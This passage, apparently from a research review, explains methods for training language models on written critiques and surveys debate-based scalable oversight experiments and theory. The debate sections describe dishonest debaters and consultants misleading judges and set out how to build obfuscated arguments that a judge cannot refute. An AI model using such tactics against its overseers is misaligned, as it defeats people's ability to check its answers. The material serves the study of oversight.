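The advantage in step 4 is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts succeed and all the revisions do, each revision has an advantage of 0.75. If the revisions were compared only with each other, every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from critiques that always worked.

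The model wrote the revision with a critique in view, so it may be an unlikely answer to the prompt alone. The standard correction multiplies the update by

π(revision | prompt) / π(revision | prompt, critique)

If each of 100 tokens is 10 percent less likely without the critique, this factor is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Correcting with the factor makes the average update the same as in ordinary reward training, which removes most of the benefit of the critique. The factor also varies enormously between revisions, which makes the updates noisy. Song and colleagues left the factor out and got more stable training and better results.

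Their second remedy trains the model to predict the critique from the prompt and the answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This gives a training signal even when every rollout fails. Predicting critiques never shows the model a better answer, but the model uses the same weights to predict critiques and write answers. To predict that a critic will object to the sign error in the equation example, it has to represent the error internally, which may help the model avoid it. In a simplified model of early training, the researchers prove that rewards alone can leave parts of this representation almost unchanged, while sufficiently varied critiques can train them.

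The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. The table shows the quality of the learner's first attempts, with no critique in the prompt. The first four rows give the percentage of correct answers, and LitBench, a creative-writing test, uses a scale of 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | Reward, one attempt | Reward, two attempts | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
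|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods helped a great deal on two of the puzzles but only a little on mathematics. On Binary Matrix, rewarding both attempts was almost enough. The critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the gains probably came from the stronger model's knowledge.

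### Adding revisions when every attempt fails

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Critique-GRPO, which uses revisions to learn from groups of rollouts that would otherwise have no effect because all their advantages are zero. When all the first attempts at a problem fail, the model sees critiques of them and revises them. The method then adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. If any of them is correct, the rewards differ and the policy can learn. The method also gives extra weight to tokens in the revisions that the policy currently finds unlikely, and it drops the KL penalty.

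Step-by-step critiques led to far more correct revisions than simpler feedback did. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts on 29 percent of its training problems. When told only that its solution was wrong, it produced a correct revision on 7.1 percent of these problems. Adding the right final answer didn't help (6.9 percent), but a step-by-step critique raised the figure to 55.4 percent.

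The gains from training were smaller. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1 percent over eight benchmarks when trained using Critique-GRPO with step-by-step critiques, compared with 42.7 percent for the best reward-only method. For the stronger Qwen3-8B, the averages were 68.3 and 64.5 percent. With critiques that only marked answers as incorrect, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.6 percent, so nearly half of its gain over the best reward-only method required no explanation of the mistake.

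The average also depends heavily on two small tests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, each of which counts as much as a far larger benchmark. Together they account for more than four fifths of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B. The same caution applies to the gains from each part of the method. Adding a random revision contributed 0.6 points, choosing better revisions 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens 3.1. Having the revisions appears to matter less than making the policy learn from their unfamiliar parts.

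### Putting the critique before the answer

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a *feedback-conditional policy*. They collect the model's answers and a critique of each, then train the model to produce each answer when given the prompt and the critique of that answer. When the model is used after training, the prompt includes a favorable critique, such as one calling the answer correct and clear, and the model writes an answer that fits the critique.

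A perfectly trained model of this kind follows Bayes' rule:

π(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) P(*c* | *x*, *y*)

Here π₀ is the original policy and P(*c* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that the critic would write critique *c* about answer *y*. Suppose the critic praises 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the original policy is right 10 percent of the time, asking for a praiseworthy answer raises its accuracy to 67 percent. If it is right 0.1 percent of the time, its accuracy rises to only 1.8 percent. Luo and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which the model repeatedly answers when given favorable critiques, receives new critiques and trains on those.

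The first stage raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0 to 28.8 percent, and the second raised it to 38.7 percent. GRPO, using scores from the same critic, reached 38.4 percent, so the written critiques worked about as well as scores in this test.

The model had clearly learned to use the critiques. On MATH-500, it answered correctly 68.5 percent of the time when the prompt contained a favorable critique and 17.1 percent when the critique called the answer incoherent. A critique mentioning superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7 to 74.3 percent. This sensitivity can also destabilize training, as happened when the favorable critiques praised brevity and the answers kept getting shorter.

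Luo and colleagues also tried training the model only to write critiques, without any reward. With their short, general critiques, the model's average fell to 9.1 percent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues took the same approach with detailed critiques and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on their eight benchmarks from 32.0 to 34.8 percent, a much smaller gain than from reinforcement learning. Predicting critiques seems to work best when added to reward training, which is how Song and colleagues use it.

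### Shuffled and uninformative critiques

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) varied only the critique, to separate its effect from the effect of simply getting to revise. Qwen3-8B revised its answers to WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. Its original answers had averaged 72.3 points.

| Critique given for the revision | Gain in points |
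|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| A critique of this answer | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain came without any critique. The shuffled critiques, which had the right style but the wrong content, helped less than having no critique. The remaining 1.8 points therefore depended on the critique matching the answer.

The benefit also depended on the model doing the revising. Replacing the critic with a larger model raised the critiques' quality ratings but hardly improved the revisions on average. Using a larger reviser with the same critiques improved the revisions substantially.

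After these comparisons, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with direct preference optimization to prefer its revisions to its original answers. Critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model, had improved the revisions by only 1.5 points, but training on those revisions improved first answers by 3.1. The critic trained specifically to help Qwen3-8B had improved revisions by 2.78 points, and training on those improved first answers by 3.6. The gap between the two critics probably narrowed because the researchers used only revisions that a judge preferred to the original, which filtered out many of the failures caused by poor critiques.

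As a control during training, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Training on the resulting revisions improved first attempts less than training with full critiques did, on both logic puzzles and mathematics. Training on shuffled critiques would be a stricter test because it would keep their length and style and remove only their relevance.

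### Comparing predictions with and without the feedback

Self-distillation uses feedback without generating a revised answer. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduce *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO). After the model has answered, a copy of it, the *self-teacher*, is given the prompt and the feedback. The self-teacher calculates the probability it would now give to each possible token at each position in the original answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the self-teacher's. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for learning from users' messages works on the same principle.

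For a possible token *v* at a given position, let π(*v*) be the policy's probability and *q*(*v*) the self-teacher's. The basic version of SDPO minimizes the KL divergence between the two distributions,

KL(π ‖ *q*) = Σ π(*v*) log(π(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

while holding *q* fixed. If each token has its own logit θ(*v*), the update to that logit is proportional to

π(*v*) (*A*(*v*) − *Ā*), where *A*(*v*) = log *q*(*v*) − log π(*v*)

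and *Ā* is the average of *A* under the policy. This is the earlier formula for a tabular policy, with *A*(*v*) in place of the reward. A token gets a positive signal if the feedback makes it more likely and a negative one if the feedback makes it less likely.

In step 4, the model has written "2*x* = 9" and has to choose a sign. Suppose it gives the plus sign a probability of 0.10. If the critique raises this to 0.80, the signal is log(0.80/0.10), or about 2.1. If the critique raises it only to 0.12, the signal is about 0.18. If the model ignores the critique, the probabilities stay the same, so the signal is zero and training doesn't change the model.

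The central limit of self-distillation is that, at each update, the policy can learn from the feedback only what the model can already use when the feedback is in its prompt. If a correction doesn't change the model's behavior in conversation, self-distillation on that correction won't change it either. The three signals are 3, 0.26 and 0 bits. These values correspond to the single-case version of usable information, with the current model as the only available predictor.

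The limit can rise during training, because the self-teacher improves along with the policy. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the trained policy became more accurate than the initial self-teacher. On recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, while GRPO reached 41.2 percent. SDPO still beat GRPO when its signals were averaged over each answer, giving every token the same advantage, so the feedback helped even when training ignored which tokens it concerned.

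SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, as one would expect if larger models make better use of feedback in their prompts. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

The formula does not account for whether the feedback is right. If a wrong critique changes the self-teacher's predictions as much as a correct one would, it produces an equally strong signal. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns more generally that models trained to use critiques may learn to follow even mistaken ones.

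### Error messages the model could not learn from

The feedback in SDPO can include a program's error messages and, if another rollout solved the same problem, that rollout's solution. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much SDPO depends on these solutions by sampling only one rollout per problem, so that no other rollout's solution was available. On FiNER, a task that involves labeling financial terms in company filings, SDPO did much worse with one rollout than with eight. They conclude on their project page that SDPO "largely fails to learn from environment feedback alone".

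They also used Manufactoria, a task on which the model almost never succeeds. The model has to write a program in an unfamiliar language for a machine that reads colored symbols from a tape one at a time. For example, the program might have to accept every tape that contains the sequence BRBR. Detailed feedback explains how each program failed.

Their own method, *reflection-enhanced self-distillation* (RESD), has the model interpret the feedback first. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what would have avoided it. It also adds general lessons to a "playbook" that it keeps for later problems. The self-teacher then reads the reflection, the playbook, the original feedback, and any solution the model has already found for that problem. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, trained with one rollout at a time.

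| Training | Manufactoria tasks solved | Manufactoria test cases passed | FiNER tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 25.3% | 39.3% |
| SDPO | 1.0% | 37.7% | 40.9% |
| SDPO, also trained on its own successes | 0.6% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| RESD | 35.8% | 77.0% | 53.7% |

SDPO learned something from the error messages in Manufactoria, since its programs passed more test cases, but hardly any passed all of them. In one attempt at the BRBR task, the feedback showed that the program had wrongly rejected the tape GBRBR. The reflection traced this to the starting state, which rejected a leading G instead of skipping it and continuing to search.

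The model wrote this reflection from material it already had, so it made the feedback more usable without adding Shannon information. The reflection also strengthened the training signal. The self-teacher's predictions differed more from the policy's under RESD than under SDPO, especially at words that set the model's approach to the problem.

Removing the reflections from the self-teacher's prompt reduced the share of Manufactoria test cases passed from 77.0 to 51.4 percent. Removing the playbook or the stored solutions reduced it to about 60 percent. On FiNER, none of these changes lowered the score by more than two points. Also training on the model's own successes closes most of the gap between plain SDPO and RESD on FiNER, which fits the researchers' view that SDPO relies mainly on successful answers.

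Hübotter and colleagues' results show that this reliance is only partial. When the self-teacher saw only the output of the failed program, SDPO still raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 27.9 to 39.9 percent. Adding successful sibling solutions raised it to 48.3 percent. On individual problems that the model almost never solved, SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling, even though it had no successful attempt to learn from until then. The results probably differ from those on Manufactoria because LiveCodeBench programs are in Python, whose error messages a model has seen many times in pretraining, while Manufactoria's language is new to it.

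At first, RESD improved faster than GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, but it could become unstable later. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest switching to GRPO once successes are common. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) proposes using GRPO for correct rollouts and self-distillation for failed ones throughout training.

### When self-distillation makes a model worse

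Feedback that changes the self-teacher's predictions a lot can still teach the wrong lesson. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied mathematics training in which the self-teacher saw a complete, correct solution. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, often writes words such as "wait" and "maybe" as it reasons. On its own, it averaged 13,054 tokens per problem, including 183 of these words. With a solution in the prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens, including only 9 of these words.

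Self-distillation passes this confidence on to the policy. Suppose that at some point the policy assigns "wait" a probability of 0.30, while the self-teacher, which was given the solution, assigns it 0.01. The signal is log(0.01/0.30), or about −3.4, which strongly discourages the policy from stopping to check. In use, the model has no solution to rely on, and checking may be its only way to catch a mistake.

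The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written itself. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8 to 20.2 percent when it had written the answers with the solutions in view, but only to 51.0 percent when it had written them unaided. Wrong training data can't explain the difference, since every answer in both sets was correct. But the guided answers were also much shorter, so we can't tell from this comparison whether accuracy fell because they expressed less doubt or because they contained less reasoning in general.

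SDPO with full solutions lowered the AIME result by about 40 percent, while GRPO raised it slightly. The drop was smaller when the self-teacher was given only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning that led to it, but the model still scored lower than before training.

In chemistry, by contrast, SDPO made answers both shorter and more accurate. Hübotter and colleagues report 80.0 percent accuracy for Olmo3-7B after five hours of training, compared with at most 57.5 percent for GRPO. Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to how varied the problems are. A model can learn a narrow set of question types without much exploration, but it needs to explore and correct itself on unfamiliar mathematics problems.

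Developers therefore face a trade-off when they choose what to show the self-teacher. Feedback with too little information barely changes the self-teacher's predictions, while a full solution can train the policy to reason as if it had already been given the answer.

### When language feedback provably beats reward

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* gives conditions under which written feedback makes learning much faster. The learner repeatedly chooses an action, such as a solution to a problem, and reads feedback on it without seeing the reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses about the task, each detailed enough to determine the reward of every action. A *hypothesis verifier* gives each hypothesis a loss of 0 if it is consistent with the feedback and a positive loss otherwise. The learner discards hypotheses that fit the feedback badly and uses the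 rest to choose its next action.

The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how long the learner can remain uncertain about rewards. In a sequence of actions, an action counts as new if two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier actions, within a small tolerance, but still disagree noticeably about this action's reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is new. The ordinary eluder dimension has the same definition, but for a learner that observes rewards instead of feedback.

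Suppose a problem has *L* steps with *S* options each, and only one complete solution is right. The last column gives the size of the dimension, ignoring constant factors, for 5 steps with 10 options each.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | *S*^*L* | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | *L* | 5 |
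| The complete solution | 1 | 1 |

If the learner receives only a reward, each failure rules out a single solution. If the feedback also locates the first mistake, the learner can get step 1 right, then step 2, and so on, trying at most 10 options for each. The maximum number of attempts then grows linearly with the number of steps rather than exponentially. If the feedback also corrects the mistake, the learner doesn't have to search within each step.

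The paper proves that, for a learning algorithm called HELiX, the total reward lost over *T* attempts grows no faster than *T*^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, ignoring logarithmic terms and a factor for the size of the hypothesis set. If the dimension is finite, the average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee requires a verifier that can detect when feedback contradicts a hypothesis. Suppose the learner can't detect that "Step 4 subtracts 1 on the right" contradicts a hypothesis on which its solution was correct. If it misses every other contradiction too, every hypothesis keeps a loss of 0 and the learner can't discard any. Two hypotheses that predict different rewards for an action will both remain after any number of attempts, so the sequence of new actions never ends. The dimension is then infinite, as it is for random text, and the bound gives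 no guarantee. A verifier that misreads the feedback can do more harm, because it may lead the learner to discard the true hypothesis. The proof rules this out by assuming that the true hypothesis has the lowest expected loss, although it can be extended to allow small errors.

Learning may still be possible when the dimension is infinite. If the feedback names the best action, the learner can succeed on its next attempt even if it never works out the rewards of the other actions.

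The theorem concerns a learner that keeps the feedback in its context and does not change its weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use it to explain why critiques help Critique-GRPO find correct solutions, but the theorem doesn't show that training will make this improvement last.

The paper also tests a version of HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Battleship and Minesweeper. The model proposed several hypotheses, suggested an action for each, and scored every action under every hypothesis. It earned more reward this way than when it reasoned from a single hypothesis. The researchers leave open how reliably language models can propose hypotheses that are both varied and faithful to the feedback.

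## Debates that leave the judge no more accurate

The methods in the previous section give a critique to the model being trained. In a debate, the critique goes to a judge instead, and a sound objection doesn't help if the judge can't tell it from an unsound one.

### How debate is supposed to help

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. This setup rewards honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023).

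In the original debate design, the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, the second disputes a single call to a software library, and the disagreement comes down to which version of the library is in use. The judge can check that without reading the rest of the code. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, it contains a million basic claims, but the debate follows one path and the judge checks only the claim at the end.

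Barnes and Christiano recount the theoretical result behind this hope in *Debate update*. With perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can supervise answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Most experiments use a simpler format in which each side writes a few short arguments and the judge reads them all.

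### What debate has to beat

The simplest comparison for debate is with the same judge deciding alone. Many studies also use consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that the experimenters assign to it. The assigned answer is wrong half of the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant gets 50 percent of the answers right. Debate may therefore beat consultancy merely because consultancy misleads the judge.

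In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it considers right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran this with Gemini 1.5 Pro in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and the model chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of the questions, depending on the type of task. A judge could match that score by always agreeing with the model. *Double consultancy* gives the judge two independent cases, one for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out that a one-turn debate gives the judge the same thing, because neither side can reply to the other.

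### Arguments that did not help readers

The early experiments used people as both debaters and judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they argued for either the right answer or a wrong one in up to 500 characters and chose supporting quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could also search the story in that time.

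The researchers picked the wrong option differently in each of three groups of questions, and they report accuracy separately for each group. Judges who had only the story were right 62.5 to 70.2 percent of the time. Adding the quotations raised accuracy to between 72.3 and 74.0 percent, but it was only 67.7 to 71.7 percent when judges had the arguments as well. Many judges may have barely read the arguments, since the median time per question was 57 seconds with them and 54 without. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them partway through.

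The debates may have failed because the two sides never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept only the better half of their judges, allowed five minutes per judgement, and let judges abstain. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent without any arguments, and right 72.2 percent and wrong 20.7 percent with arguments and counter-arguments. When the payments encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure, they were wrong on about 13 to 14 percent of questions either way. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

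### Gains when the judge cannot read the text

Results improved when researchers hid the story from the judge. Michael and colleagues recruited debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, who could read the story and show the judge short quotations that the software verified as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with language models as debaters. The GPT-4 Turbo results come from that paper, and the others come from Michael and colleagues.

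| Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

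These gains may have come largely from seeing more of the hidden text rather than from reasoning better about it. A judge who can't see the story starts with almost no relevant evidence, and each genuine quotation supplies some. The failure of the GPT-4 debaters fits this explanation. They gave the judge 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 from human debaters, and often repeated quotations the judge had already seen. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

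But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Human consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story on average and human debaters 3.5 percent, yet judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debates. In a debate, the opponent can quote a decisive passage that a dishonest consultant could leave out. In 52 percent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

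Kenton and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by including tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, using Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and four language models as judges. On the three tasks where the judge couldn't see the article, debate made every judge more accurate than it was unaided, except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all four judges did better when given the article than they did with debate.

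On the text tasks without an article, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made Gemma 7B less accurate, and also Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Debate still beat consultancy on every type of task, so it would have looked successful throughout if consultancy had been the only baseline.

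Kenton and colleagues did find one advantage of debate over open consultancy. When the stronger model had chosen a wrong answer, judges noticed much more often if an opponent argued against it. But with an opponent, judges also sided with the stronger model somewhat less often when it was right.

When the judge can already read everything, an opponent has no hidden passage to reveal. The debate can then help only by making information the judge already has easier to use, as decryption did for the learner with the encrypted correction.

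### A critic that knows better, and a judge that checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) examines when debate leaves the judge no more accurate. In its debates, the judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and arguments from a critic, which is a copy of the proposer. The paper compares this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so the researchers could check every verdict automatically.

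They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict to see how often it had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
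| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pairing to 7.3 points, which was still significant. In the successful pairings, debate helped mostly by reducing the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before.

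The gains from debate followed the *critic–judge gap*, which is how much better the critic classifies answers than a judge who sees only the problem and the answer. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better. In the other two, it was 0.7 points better or slightly worse, so even a judge who adopted all its verdicts would have gained little or nothing. The debater was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage does not explain why debate failed in two of them.

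The judge also has to test the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where this worked. The task was to build a rooted tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposed program declared the task impossible only when *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it independently, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the sum has to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

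In one case where debate failed, a program gave correct results for every *n* from 1 upwards but not for *n* = 0. The critic pointed out this specific error, which was easy to check. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0, although the program had no such rule. It then confidently dismissed the objection, so the feedback had no effect on the verdict.

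Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in the three successes and both missing in the two failures, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If the critic was no better than the judge, more careful checking might not have helped much. The successes were also the most capable pairings and included both puzzle pairings. The reviewers read only a sample of the code transcripts, about 20 for each combination of verdict and correct answer.

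In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so developers could have gotten almost equally good labels by using the critic's verdict directly. A separate judge is most valuable when the critic may be dishonest, but these critics could take whichever side they thought was right.

Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time with judges who saw the whole debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. Human debates may benefit more from replies. In the study by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the judges' mistakes came in debates they had ended after one round, before either side could respond to the other.

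### An error that neither debater can find

The critic in the tree problem could name an input on which the program failed. But sometimes a critic knows that an argument is wrong and can't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano saw this happen in 2020, in debates between people about physics questions, and called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the candidate factors up to its square root into two ranges, and argues that neither range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false but can't say which, because that would require progress on finding the factor. Whichever range the honest debater disputes,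 the opponent splits it in half again. After 20 rounds the ranges are about a million times smaller, and an honest debater who guessed each time has about a one in a million chance of having reached the range with the factor.

The judge sees a long argument in which every step anyone checks turns out to be right, while an opponent correctly insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. If the judge accepts such objections, sound arguments lose too, but rejecting them means that a true objection has no effect.

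Barnes and Christiano don't think that RSA-2048 would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain why factoring is hard and why a failure to find the factor therefore proves little. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they saw no comparable explanation for the honest side to give. They describe how to build an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that would certainly or probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After many such steps, the claims together support the wrong answer, and some of them are probably false. Even the dishonest debater doesn't know which ones.

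The theoretical result for debate avoids this problem only by assuming unlimited computing power, so the honest debater can find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust a large argument only if they could find a flaw even if there were only one, or if the argument would survive a few flaws.

### Replacing the accusation with a probability

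*Prover–estimator debate*, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, no longer requires the critic to locate the error. A prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. An estimator gives probabilities for whether the subclaims are true. The prover then picks one subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. This continues for several levels until a person judges the last claim. The prover's reward in that final round is

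*a* × (*v* − *p*)

where *p* is the estimator's probability, *v* is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise, and *a* is +1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it called it about right. The estimator receives the opposite amount. In earlier rounds, the estimator's newer probabilities take the place of the person, so the prover earns a reward by catching inconsistencies.

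Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls the probability too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, which averages to zero. The prover therefore gains nothing by obfuscating, and the estimator never has to find the false claim.

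The prover also gets a small reward when its original answer agrees with a random draw from the estimator's initial probability. With *d* levels of argument, an honest prover can expect a total of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), provided that it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is *stable*. For any prover that gives the right answer to a share *c* of the questions, some estimator can hold the average total to

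*c* / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is an error that the estimator can shrink with more computing. A prover therefore does best by answering correctly.

The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A ten-step proof fails if any step is wrong. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, each step has only a 10 percent chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 10. Stability is a precise version of Barnes and Christiano's idea of an argument that survives a few flaws.

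The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A prover that can support a true answer only with an unstable argument will lose, and the judge will not benefit from the prover's correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker to verify mathematical claims and keeping the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

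The protocol can also require many debates, because the number needed for a useful training signal grows with ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. With five levels, ρ^*d* is about 1,000 when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this factor alone is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The guarantee also covers only average rewards, so a single debate can still end in a wrong verdict. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the way an earlier version defined stability. The researchers have not yet tested the protocol with language models.

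### Judges who already have an opinion

In the experiments with hidden stories, judges had no reason to favor either answer, but people who evaluate real models often have beliefs about the subject or about how reliable the model is.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant.

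| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Both groups improved by about seven points after a debate, so the skeptics' prior beliefs did not keep them from using the arguments. Debate's advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream group, but for the skeptics it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Much of debate's advantage in the mainstream group came from the harm done by consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Mainstream judges who had been right kept the right answer only 39.5 percent of the time after hearing such a consultant.

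The models could cite reference sources, so part of the improvement after debate may again come from new evidence. Rahman and colleagues did not include a group that read the sources without a debate.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead studied people's beliefs about the model. They told 192 people that a language model was usually but not always right, and gave each of them four difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. All participants could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

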